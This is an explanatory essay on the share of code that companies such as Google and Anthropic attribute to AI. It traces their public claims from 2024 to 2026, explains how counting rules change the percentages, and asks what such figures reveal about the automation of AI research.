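# The share of code written by AI as a public indicator of research automation

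## What does it mean to say that AI wrote a share of a company's code?

In April 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, reported that AI was generating 75% of all new code at the company, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers were approving it. *Cloud Next ‘26* (Pichai, 2026), a news round-up for Google's cloud customers, gives the figure in a passage on how the company tries out its own technology before selling it. Executives at other technology firms have made similar claims since 2024. Such a figure is a code share, the percentage of a firm's code, over some period and by some rule of counting, that the firm attributes to AI.

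The 75% figure is a percentage of code across all of Google. The company also runs a search engine, a browser and a maps service, so a lot of that code has nothing to do with AI research. Code is also only one of the things that programmers and researchers produce. Someone seeing the figure without this context will probably think that machines now do three quarters of the programming at Google, and because Google also builds AI models, may then infer that AI now does most of the work of making the next AI. Both might turn out to be partly right, but the figure alone doesn't establish either.

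### The life of a code change

Suppose a program for training an AI model crashes whenever it tries to read an empty data file. Someone asks for a fix, and an engineer reads the error report, finds the faulty part of the program and drafts a change. Code is usually measured in lines, the rows of text in a file. This fix might add six lines and delete two.

The engineer saves the edits as a commit, a recorded set of changes with an author's name, a date and a short note on what changed. The engineer then proposes one or more commits to colleagues for review as a pull request. According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, Google calls a code submission a "changelist" and now tracks how many its engineers submit.

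During review, automated tests check that the change does what it should and breaks nothing else, and at least one colleague usually reads it. The reviewer may ask for a different approach, and the engineer may revise the draft several times. If the reviewer approves, the engineer merges the change into the project's main codebase, the shared copy that everybody else builds on. Plenty of drafted code is never merged, because the author drops it, a reviewer turns it down, or someone finds a simpler fix.

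Release comes last, and large firms tend to do it in steps. *The Pulse #113*, an issue of the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer from the time when Google's figure was 25%, describes heavy use of automated testing at Google, along with "canarying" (giving a new version to a small group of users first) and feature flags (switches that turn a piece of new code on or off). If a change still causes trouble, engineers can reverse it (a rollback). The issue treats the 25% as less interesting than the words that followed it in Pichai's statement, that engineers had "reviewed and accepted" the code.

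AI can take part at almost any point along this path. It can draft the fix, write the tests or comment on a colleague's pull request. But a code share measures the drafting, whether the firm counts the lines as the AI produces them or only after the merge. Deciding that the crash is worth fixing adds no lines, and neither does finding its cause, which may take a day even if the fix itself takes two minutes. The percentage would be the same whether a human or an AI did that work.

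### Autocomplete and coding agents

Drafting has changed a great deal since the first of these claims. An autocomplete tool suggests the next characters or lines while a person types. In the example of the crashing program, the engineer has already found the faulty spot and decided that the program should skip empty files. She types the first few words of the instruction, the tool suggests the rest, and she presses a key to accept it.

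A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps on its own. Here the engineer might give it only the error report. The agent searches the codebase for the cause, edits the file, and runs the tests. If they fail, it reads the failures and tries again, then opens a pull request for her to review.

The six new lines could be identical in the two cases. Counted by line, AI wrote perhaps five of them with autocomplete and all six with the agent, so its share of the code rises from 83% to 100%. But with autocomplete, the engineer diagnosed the problem and chose the fix, and the tool mostly saved her typing, whereas the agent did the diagnosis and chose the fix itself, leaving her to set the task and judge the result. "Written by AI" can therefore describe anything from faster typing to the delegation of a whole job, and a company that moves from one to the other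 may see its percentage rise only slightly.

Google's 75% seems to include both code that AI completed from engineers' prompts and code written by agents. Pichai wrote that the company was "now shifting to truly agentic workflows", which suggests the change was still under way. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) made the change sound more complete, saying that engineers used to give prompts for AI to finish and now supervise autonomous digital teams.

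Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model gives a better idea of the mixture. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian-language site ixbt.com, relays two of the report's findings. AI had written more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but engineers had delegated only 11.9% of pull requests entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. The 75% and 11.9% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures code and the second measures pull requests, which vary enormously in size. Still, unless the fully delegated pull requests are far bigger than the rest, most of the AI-written code at DeepMind arrived in changes that a person had also worked on.

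By that autumn Pichai himself no longer found the measure useful. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* quotes him calling the number "like meaningless" because AI deeply influences every part of the code that Google touches. Influence is a much looser test than authorship. If any AI involvement is enough for a line to count, the share rises to 100% and stays there, and it no longer distinguishes accepting a suggestion from delegating a project.

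### Where code writing falls in AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems, from choosing ideas to interpreting the results of experiments. It includes research on making the systems safe as well as more capable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into four stages, which a made-up project can illustrate. A researcher suspects that a language model would learn better if its training text contained fewer near-identical documents.

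**Choosing ideas.** Dozens of other suspicions could be tested on the same computers, so somebody has to decide whether this one is worth testing. AI can help with this to some extent. Chan and colleagues point to an early experiment from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance), and in some cases did so better than human experts.

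**Designing experiments.** The researcher has to decide what counts as "near-identical", write and debug a program that removes the duplicates, and assemble the filtered and unfiltered datasets for comparison. Chan and colleagues place writing code in this stage, along with collecting or generating data. This is also where they report significant gains by coding agents and wide adoption of the tools.

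Running a small experiment may mean little more than starting the program. A large one needs many machines at once, and people have to spread the work across them and watch for signs of failure. People overseeing a big training run rely on rules of thumb and intervene while it is running. AI systems might help with that, but Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well they do it.

**Analysing results.** Suppose the model trained on filtered text does slightly better. The researcher must decide whether the difference is real, what caused it and what to try next. AI already draws the charts and looks for patterns across runs.

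Writing code is mainly one task within one of the four stages, though launching a run or plotting a result also takes some code. Chan and colleagues call software engineering a key component of AI R&D, which is a reasonable starting point for defending the code share as an indicator. But AI could write every line of the duplicate-removing program while a person chose the idea, defined what counts as a duplicate, fixed the training run when it ran into trouble and decided what the result meant.

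DeepMind's report on Argon describes something close to that arrangement. According to ixbt.com, people remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training. Designing experiments belongs to the same stage as writing code, so even within that stage AI had taken over drafting code faster than it had taken over the thinking behind the code.

Chan and colleagues cite Google's earlier figure of 50% as a sign of widespread adoption, but they don't include the code share among the 14 metrics they propose for tracking the automation of AI research. Those metrics include how researchers divide their time, how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and which actions a company lets its AI systems take without human approval. They think no single metric is enough and recommend reading several together.

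### Partial and full automation

Chan and colleagues define the automation of AI R&D as the use of AI to carry out parts of the four-stage pipeline. This ranges from a researcher using AI to suggest hypotheses to a company deploying teams of artificial researchers that do everything. Research automation here similarly means the extent to which AI systems, not people, carry out AI R&D, including its decisions. Decisions are the part that a count of code is most likely to miss.

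Fully automated AI research is AI R&D that proceeds with no human direction, execution or review. By this strict definition, a laboratory where AI systems design, run and analyse every experiment is not fully automated if a scientist still sets the questions and checks the answers before anyone acts on them. Chan and colleagues expect that people may move towards this kind of checking as AI does more of the rest, which would make review one of the last human tasks to be automated. Full automation would then be hard to detect from outside, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it leaves the same record of approvals as a careful one.

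People in the industry often speak of "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. They use the term for both partial and full automation, so their statements can sound contradictory. Hindustan Times quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". The same month, Google's chief executive told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview titled *Sundar Pichai*, that the company was "pretty far from the end state of RSI" and described agents working alongside human researchers. Big Technology's digest of the interview, *Far from RSI?*, describes that end state as a full loop without human intervention. At the end of November, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu,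 credited self-improvement with speeding up the laboratory's work and added that human oversight would remain essential. These statements can all be true if AI is doing part of the research and people are doing the rest.

### Why a government might watch the number

Full automation of AI research could concern states mainly because of its possible speed. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that yield more capable systems, which then find more improvements, with many copies working around the clock as long as there are computers to run them. They caution that the evidence for this is limited and that shortages of computing power could slow it down. If it did happen, destructive capabilities could arrive sooner, including ones related to weapons of mass destruction, and a state that expected a rival to get there first might want to act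 beforehand. Some proposals for deterrence therefore treat fully automated AI research as a point at which rivals would react. The broader idea of an interstate threshold is an agreed or declared level of research automation at which states would consult, inspect or act. Any such threshold requires some way to tell how close a laboratory is, and private companies hold most of the relevant information. The code share is already public, fits in a headline and has been rising, so someone in government will probably be tempted to use it.

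Getting from Google's 75% to a conclusion about such a threshold takes three inferences. The first is that if AI writes more of the code, then AI is doing more of the work or people are getting more of it finished. The second is that an AI that does the programming is also taking over the research, including its choices and judgements. The third is that a rival government may believe what a company says publicly, which is uncertain because companies can make such claims easily and have their own reasons for making them. Each inference can fail separately. Google's count might be accurate and its programmers might be working much faster, while people still made every important research decision. Or AI might have taken over those decisions too, and a rival government might still have no good reason to believe the company that announced it.

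## What have companies claimed, and when?

Google gave the first of its public figures on an earnings call in October 2024, when Pichai told investors that AI was generating more than a quarter of all new code at the company. McKenna (2024), in *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, set the remark against complaints that technology firms were spending enormous sums on AI without showing any effect on productivity or savings. The figure gave Pichai an answer to those complaints. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose roughly 6% the next morning, but the code figure probably had little to do with the rise, because Alphabet had also beaten profit forecasts and its cloud revenue was up 35% on the year.

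In August 2025 a Google senior vice president wrote that AI "helps generate" 30% of the company's new code (Fitzpatrick, 2025, *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter*), which is a looser claim than saying AI generates it. In April 2026 Pichai put the share at 75%. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* describes the climb as fast, though the share rose by only about five points in the ten months to August 2025 and then by 45 points in the next eight. Better tools or a change in what Google counted may explain the jump, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

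Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that software had written between 20% and 30% of the code in the company's repositories and some of its projects, according to Thubron in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, gives the same claim as "about 30%", the top of Nadella's range. Nadella was describing the code in Microsoft's repositories, whereas Google's figures are for new code, so ranking the two companies by these figures makes little sense.

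For OpenAI, Nolan reports only one researcher's remark about his own coding, which can't be taken as a company-wide figure. The researcher, who posts under the pseudonym Roon, was asked how much of his coding AI did and answered, "100%, I don't write code anymore".

Companies that use AI heavily but don't build frontier models (the most capable models of their day) have made similar claims, a number of which Thubron collected in May 2026. Airbnb's chief executive put the share at 60%, Shopify's president at well over half, and DoorDash's chief executive at "well north of half", probably nearer two thirds. Snap claimed more than 65% of new code and Robinhood about 50%. The lowest figures came from Fubo, at about 35%, and Compass, at 30% to 40%. Chime, a financial technology firm, had the steepest rise. Its share of shipped code went from 29% to 84% in four months, but it was counting "AI-assisted"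 development. Thubron compared these claims to a "bragging-rights fight" and warned that the numbers don't always measure the same thing.

Nolan also mentions an outside study, published in *Science* in January 2026, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions (small self-contained pieces of a program) from the United States that it examined on the code-hosting site GitHub. The study covers one language on one site, so it doesn't contradict any company's claim, but it suggests that the companies announcing figures of 60% or more weren't typical at the time.

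Thubron's list includes only North American firms. A government comparing American and Chinese laboratories would also want figures for Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

### Amodei's forecast and whether it came true

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most complicated record. It began with a March 2025 interview in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. He didn't say whose code he meant. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gathered the relevant statements that October in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*.

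Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the low single digits until February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. So even if Amodei meant only his own company, he was forecasting a rise from a few per cent to 90% in about half a year.

In September 2025 two reporters at The Information checked the forecast and found that it had not come true. Part of their evidence was an answer from Claude, which gave the forecast an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for such exact numbers. The reporters also spoke to Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI. He could believe that AI was writing or drafting 90% of frontend code, the parts of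 a website or app that users see, but he thought the share was significantly lower for backend code.

The same month, Amodei said AI wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He complained that people thought his forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he went further, telling Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this was true "on many teams" but not uniformly, though journalists repeated his first answer.

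The qualification matters a lot. If AI writes 90% of the merged code on half of a company's teams and 20% on the other half, and every team merges the same amount of code, the company-wide share is 55%.

Greenblatt concluded that the forecast had probably failed, even when read generously as a claim about Anthropic alone. He would count code that ends up in the company's repositories and comes from the sort of work its employees do or might have done. He would not count code that AI models produce during their own training, and probably not scripts that someone runs once and never merges. He would include code that a person might plausibly have written but that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, which helps Amodei's case.

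On this basis, he thought AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of Anthropic's teams, and that the company average was "more like 50%". He expected the share to be closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all code of any use, including one-off scripts, but he thought this was hard to measure.

Greenblatt based his 50% estimate on Amodei's public statements and private discussions with Anthropic employees. He also knew that an employee had claimed 90% for the whole company at an event called The Curve, but he judged that claim false. Outsiders can't check the private discussions, and Greenblatt had no count of his own, so his estimate is best treated as an informed guess. It fits Anthropic's later data fairly well. Claude's share of merged code rose from a few per cent in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, and a steady rise would have reached roughly 45% in October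 2025.

Greenblatt also guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to fifteen months instead of the forecast three to six, which would put it between December 2025 and June 2026. His estimate may also have been slightly early. In May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic claimed only that AI wrote "more than 80%" of its merged code, and its first company-wide count above 90% is for September, four months later. But Anthropic calls the May figure conservative, so the true share could have passed 90% sooner.

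Greenblatt was bothered most that Amodei hadn't clearly corrected himself. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand figures, especially when Amodei has an interest in his forecast looking right and in AI progress looking fast. Greenblatt had much more confidence in specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model, and wanted the company to publish the code share there or somewhere similar. He also thought that people often misquote Amodei, for instance by dropping the "may" from the twelve-month forecast, and he was glad that Amodei makes forecasts at all.

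One reader replied that the share was worth tracking to see both how close research automation is and how much Anthropic exaggerates. The reader objected to Greenblatt's guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, but did not dispute the 50% estimate.

### Anthropic's figures in 2026

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posted on X that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. He had submitted 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. He wrote that the share across Anthropic was "pretty much 100%". When Nolan reported this, an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, and the share for Claude Code's own code at about 90%. Cherny may have been generalising from his own team, which builds the tool and presumably uses it more than most.

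The spokesperson gave the same range that Amodei had given in September. If Greenblatt was right about October, either the share of merged code written by AI rose very quickly over the winter or the spokesperson was counting more than merged code.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which would mean between July 2026 and January 2027. This forecast is much stronger than AI writing 90% of the code, since it also covers engineering work other than writing code.

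In May, according to Thubron, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that Claude was writing "90%-plus" of the company's code. The following month, *When AI builds itself*, a paper from Anthropic's in-house institute, reported that Claude had authored more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May. According to a footnote, company leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the paper's figure covers only lines merged to production. Both figures could therefore be accurate, but readers could easily miss the difference. The Decoder's article on the paper had "over 90%" in the headline and "more than 80 percent" in the text.

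The share next appeared in the prospectus that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed this document, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, citing an amended version of the filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, so it could be a line, a single change or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them.

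In November, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 90% in its launch announcement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. That suggests a rise of up to about ten points since May, if Anthropic kept the same counting rule. The share of AI R&D work that Claude "leads", by the company's own rating, was only 26% in August.

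### The claims in order of date

The last column of the table but one separates forecasts, and remarks about one person or some teams, from claims about a whole company.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Figure | Wording | Kind of claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pichai, Google earnings call | Over 25% | More than a quarter of all new code | Company-wide | McKenna |
| March 2025 | Amodei, interview | 90% | "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Forecast | Redwood Research |
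| April 2025 | Nadella, Microsoft | 20–30% | "written by software" | Company's repositories and some projects | Thubron |
| August 2025 | Fitzpatrick, Google blog | 30% | "helps generate 30% of new code" | Company-wide | Fitzpatrick |
| September 2025 | Amodei, public remark | 70–90% | "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic" | Company-wide | Redwood Research |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | Half of new code | Company-wide | The Decoder |
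| October 2025 | Amodei, conversation with Benioff | 90% | "absolutely true", then "on many teams" | Company-wide, then some teams | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Amodei, Davos | Most or all | Software engineering from start to finish, in six to twelve months | Forecast | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Cherny, post on X | 100% | "pretty much 100%" across Anthropic | One person, then company-wide | Nolan |
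| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson, to the press | 70–90% | Between 70% and 90% | Company-wide | Nolan |
| By January 2026 | Roon, OpenAI researcher, post on X | 100% | "I don't write code anymore" | One person | Nolan |
| April 2026 | Pichai, Google blog | 75% | New code that AI generates and engineers review | Company-wide | The Decoder |
| By May 2026 | DoorDash's chief executive | Over 50% | "well north of half" | Company-wide | Thubron |
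| May 2026 | Rao, investment podcast | Over 90% | "90%-plus" | Company-wide | Thubron |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, policy paper | Over 80% in May | "more than 80% of the code we merge" | Company-wide | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, share prospectus | Over 90% in September | More than 90% of contributions | Company-wide | Business Standard |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, model launch | Over 90% | "more than 90% of the code" it merges | Company-wide | Pistillo and colleagues |

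Some company-wide claims are estimates rather than measurements. Anthropic describes its leaders' 90% figure as an estimate in a footnote, and Amodei's "70, 80, 90%" sounds like one. The policy paper's figure comes from a system that attributes merged lines to Claude, and, according to Infobae, the prospectus figure comes from internal records. The November figure probably has a similar basis. Anthropic's measurements therefore cover only the last few months of the record, and the public had only estimates while people were arguing about Amodei's forecast.

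### What the speakers stood to gain

Several of these claims were part of a pitch to investors. In 2024, Pichai had to justify heavy AI spending. Rao was speaking to an audience interested in investing shortly before 1 June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. By October the company was openly offering shares, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* treated the code figure as part of an effort to present Anthropic as highly productive.

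The figure also supports the company's plan for staying ahead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", Anthropic's term for using each version of Claude to help build the next. Investors who accept that plan will want evidence that it has begun to work, and a code share above 90% looks like such evidence. Shareholders can sue over a material falsehood in a prospectus, so the October figure deserves more trust than a remark on a podcast. But the legal risk doesn't help much with the missing definition, because a number can be accurate under a counting rule that nobody outside the company knows.

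Other claims helped to sell products. Pichai's 75% appeared in a post for Google's cloud customers, and Fitzpatrick's 30% came first in a list of ways Google's staff use AI, including its own Gemini models. Cherny credited all of his code to a product he runs. Infobae relays a similar point about Anthropic, that its prospectus shows Claude Code, which the company sells, doing nearly all of the company's engineering.

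Amodei had a forecast to defend when he spoke to Benioff. The policy paper instead argues that the world should have a way to slow or pause frontier AI development and to verify that every developer has complied, which sounds more urgent if AI is already doing much of the work of building AI. But the paper gives the lowest figure that Anthropic published that spring, even though the leaders' 90% was available. That makes exaggeration less likely here, although a company preparing to sell shares also gains from looking careful.

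High figures can also hurt a company. Thubron wrote while technology firms were laying off tens of thousands of people, and he thought much of the industry considered the bad publicity worth it. Rao seems to have seen the problem, since he also said that Anthropic had hired many more people because Claude made them more productive.

Companies decide for themselves when to give a figure. Pistillo and colleagues describe frontier companies' disclosures about how much AI R&D they delegate as voluntary and sporadic, with each company reporting "according to its own metrics". A company whose share of AI-written code had stalled could choose not to mention it, so public claims would tend to rise over time even if progress inside the companies was much less steady.

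## What do the percentages count?

A code share is a fraction:

code share = units of code attributed to AI ÷ all units of code counted

Each company defines the terms of this formula for itself. It chooses a unit, such as characters, lines, commits or pull requests, and when to count. It also decides how to treat code that a person and an AI both worked on, what to leave out of the total, and whose code to include. Companies may make these choices for practical reasons, such as what their tools already record, but the choices can still change the percentage by tens of points.

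### A thousand lines, counted four ways

Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines of code in a week. Engineers typed 250 of them and accepted another 150 from autocomplete. A coding agent wrote 400 that nobody changed and drafted 100 that an engineer then rewrote. Engineers pasted in the last 100 from somewhere else.

| What counts as AI-written | AI lines | Lines in the total | Code share |
|---|---|---|---|
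| Agent lines that nobody changed | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| The same, plus accepted autocomplete | 550 | 1,000 | 55% |
| The same, plus agent drafts that a person rewrote | 650 | 1,000 | 65% |
| The same, with pasted lines left out of the total | 650 | 900 | 72% |

The strictest rule is useful for measuring how much drafting the team handed over completely. The 55% rule is probably closest to what most people mean by "written by AI", since a machine produced those lines and a person kept them. Counting the rewritten drafts is easier to defend if the engineer only renamed two variables than if she changed nearly everything.

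There is also a case for leaving out pasted lines, since an engineer who moves a function from one file to another produces no new code. But pasted lines can also include code that AI wrote. Anthropic describes how, between 2023 and 2025, its staff had chatbots generate short pieces of code and copied the output into their text editors. If all 100 pasted lines in the example came from a chatbot, AI produced 75% of the full 1,000 lines, but a company that records only that lines were pasted could not tell.

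### Units, stages and teams

Characters are the finest unit in common use. When an engineer types the first half of a line and autocomplete supplies the rest, counting by character can credit half the line to each, while counting by line means crediting the whole line to one of them.

Pull requests are a much coarser unit. Suppose the 1,000 lines arrived in ten pull requests, and the agent did all its work in a single large one. Its share is then 10% by pull requests, although it drafted half the lines. If instead each of the ten contained at least one AI-written line, a rule that credits AI with any pull request it touched would give 100%. Anthropic sells companies a tool for tracking their use of Claude Code that applies a similar rule. It labels a merged pull request "claude-code-assisted" if the request contains lines that Claude Code helped to write. The label is accurate, but the percentage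 of pull requests that carry it is a poor measure of how much of the code came from AI.

Some engineers commit their work every few minutes and others once a day, so commit counts depend on habit. According to Anthropic, GitHub received roughly one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. If agents account for much of that growth and tend to commit in small steps, AI's share of commits will exceed its share of lines.

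The AI share depends on when code is counted, because a lot of code doesn't last. If an agent drafts three versions of a function and an engineer chooses one, the agent's output is three times as large when counted at the drafting stage as after the merge. Suppose that within three months of the merge the team also deletes 150 of the agent's 400 untouched lines because a feature failed, and keeps the rest. Under the 55% rule, the AI share of the surviving code is 400 lines out of 850, or 47%. None of the companies' claims since 2024 refers to code that is still in use months later.

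A count of merged code can miss some of the code closest to AI research, because researchers may run experiments from scripts that nobody ever merges. Anthropic's count of merged code is easier to verify than its leaders' higher estimate, but the estimate includes such scripts and so may cover more of the research.

The percentages also depend on whose code they include. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives Nadella's 20% to 30% as a share of the code "in some projects" at Microsoft, and nobody outside the company can tell how typical those projects were. The kind of software also matters. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a mid-2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, about the code developers had produced for work. Those who mainly used Go, JavaScript or TypeScript said agents wrote 54% to 55% of their code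 on average, compared with 48% to 51% for Java and Python. Developers working in C and C++ still wrote 38% by hand, compared with 27% for developers in general. Two firms with the same attitude to AI could therefore report different shares because one builds websites and the other builds operating systems.

### Google's 50% and Pichai's quarter

Google has published a precise formula for a code share, though not for the figures that Pichai announces. In June 2024, two engineers responsible for the company's internal programming tools, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that AI was completing 50% of code characters. They calculated this as follows:

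accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

The figure covered only autocomplete, and its denominator excluded pasted text. Chandra and Tabachnyk gave separate numbers for other tools, including one that adapted pasted code to its surroundings and accounted for about 2% of code in the editor. They also reported that autocomplete supplied half the characters even though engineers accepted only 37% of the suggestions they saw.

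Four months later, Pichai told investors that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code. Google was probably counting something else, since AI's share is very unlikely to have roughly halved between June and October while the tools were getting better and more popular.

*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers, gives two versions of the autocomplete share for the same four weeks of March 2025. The share was 28.7% with pasted text in the denominator and 70.6% without it. The engineers counted only pastes of under 1,000 characters and ignored pastes of whole files, so the difference doesn't come from copying very large files.

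The two percentages determine the shares of accepted, typed and pasted characters. If *a*, *t* and *p* are the numbers of each, then *a*/(*a*+*t*) is 0.706 and *a*/(*a*+*t*+*p*) is 0.287. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.41, the share of all characters that engineers either typed or accepted. So out of every 100 characters, about 59 were pasted, 29 came from autocomplete and 12 were typed by hand. The AI share is 29% if the total includes pasted characters and 71% if it leaves them out.

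It makes sense to count pasted text when measuring where the text entering Google's files came from, and to exclude it when measuring how much typing the tool replaced. Pichai's "more than a quarter" in October 2024 is close to the 28.7% of the following March, so he may have been using a count that included pasted text. Google hasn't confirmed this, and he might have meant a different measure, such as lines of submitted code. His remark that engineers had "reviewed and accepted" the code, quoted in TechRadar's *Alphabet CEO says more than a quarter of new code at Google*, fits either measure, since engineers accept an autocomplete suggestion with a keystroke and a finished change at the end of a code review.

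The formula also counts characters as AI-written when the engineer accepts them and doesn't subtract any that the engineer deletes a minute later. The share also depends on the tool's speed. Tabachnyk and colleagues report that reusing earlier predictions, which made suggestions appear sooner and more often, raised the share by 41% in relative terms. They wanted to measure whether a product was improving, and the formula works well for that. The average accepted suggestion added 62 characters, perhaps a line or two of code, so even a 70.6% share represents many small completions, not whole tasks delegated to AI.

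The formula doesn't cover code written by agents, which is neither typed characters nor accepted suggestions. In the 1,000-line example, it would count only the 150 autocompleted lines and the 250 typed ones, giving an AI share of 37.5%. (This assumes that all lines are equally long and leaves out the typing that went into the rewritten drafts.) Google's 75% figure from April 2026 seems to include agents' work, so the company must have extended or replaced the formula. If it did so after giving the 50% figure in autumn 2025, part of the 25-point rise may come from the change in formula.

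### How companies trace code back to AI

The text of a code file doesn't reliably show who or what wrote each line. Companies therefore have to record where code comes from as it is written, or reconstruct its history afterwards.

Google's autocomplete share comes from logs in which the editor records each suggestion and whether the engineer accepted it. These logs are very accurate for the moment of acceptance, but they cover only the tools the company logs. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), from a company that sells software for checking code, found that the average team used four AI tools and that 35% of developers used AI tools through personal accounts rather than employer-approved ones. For ChatGPT the proportion was 52%. Even at Google, according to TechSpot, some DeepMind teams may use Anthropic's Claude Code alongside Google's own models, so logs from Google's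 tools alone would miss any code those teams generate with Claude Code. This method therefore tends to understate the share of AI-written code wherever staff have a choice of tools.

For agents, a company can log each working session and compare it with the code that engineers eventually merge. Anthropic says that when someone merges a pull request, its tracking tool for customers looks for matching code in Claude Code sessions from 21 days before the merge to two days after it. The tool skips files generated by other programs, such as build outputs and the "lock files" that list the exact versions of the packages a project uses. It also skips lines of more than 1,000 characters, which a person is unlikely to have written. If a developer has rewritten code so that it differs by more than 20% from Claude's version, the tool doesn't count it as Claude's.

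In the 1,000-line week, these rules would credit the agent with its 400 untouched lines, and with the 100 rewritten ones only if the engineer had changed them lightly. Code that sat in review for a month could lose its attribution. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* calls the calculation conservative and says that it counts code only where there is "high confidence" that Claude Code was involved. That description seems fair for the numerator, but skipping generated files also shrinks the denominator, which raises the share.

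Matching can also fail for trivial reasons. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, shows companies a figure for AI's share of their committed code. In *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a reply lists several things that can shift the figure. It depends on whether the company counts all branches (parallel copies of a project) or only the one it releases. Automatic formatting of spacing and line breaks can stop the tool from recognising AI-written code. And because the scoring happens on the developer's machine, the tool has to analyse a commit on the computer where the AI wrote the code. A customer then asked how Cursor counts merges, lock files and plain documentation, all of which can add thousands of lines at once.

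Some agents also add a label to their commits, which anyone can read if the project is public. Amplifying, which counts these labels, advises readers to treat its numbers as the minimum that "provably happened", because a developer can remove a label or use a tool that never adds one. It compares its counts with AgentPack, a separate collection of 1.87 million labelled edits from April to October 2025, and finds the same ranking, with Claude Code ahead of OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The agreement makes the counting more credible, but we can't use it to estimate how much AI-written code has no label, because both collections depend on the same kinds of label.

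### What the companies disclose about their methods

Of the companies that have announced a share for all their code, Anthropic has given the fullest explanation of its figure, in a footnote. It defines its figure of more than 80% as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls this conservative because its attribution system misses some of the code Claude wrote, and because the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include automatically generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand.

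So the remaining 20% or so includes lines generated by other software as well as lines typed by people. Suppose that out of 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 80, other software generated 10, and people typed 10. Claude's share is 80% under Anthropic's rule. If the company left the lines generated by other software out of the total, as its tool for customers does, Claude's share would be 89%.

The footnote doesn't specify the size of the gaps, how Anthropic counts lines that an engineer rewrote, or whether it uses its customer tool to measure its own code. The company's own count and the tool treat generated files differently, so their rules can't be exactly the same. Still, the footnote gives the unit (lines), the stage (merged to production) and the direction of two likely errors, which is more than other companies offer.

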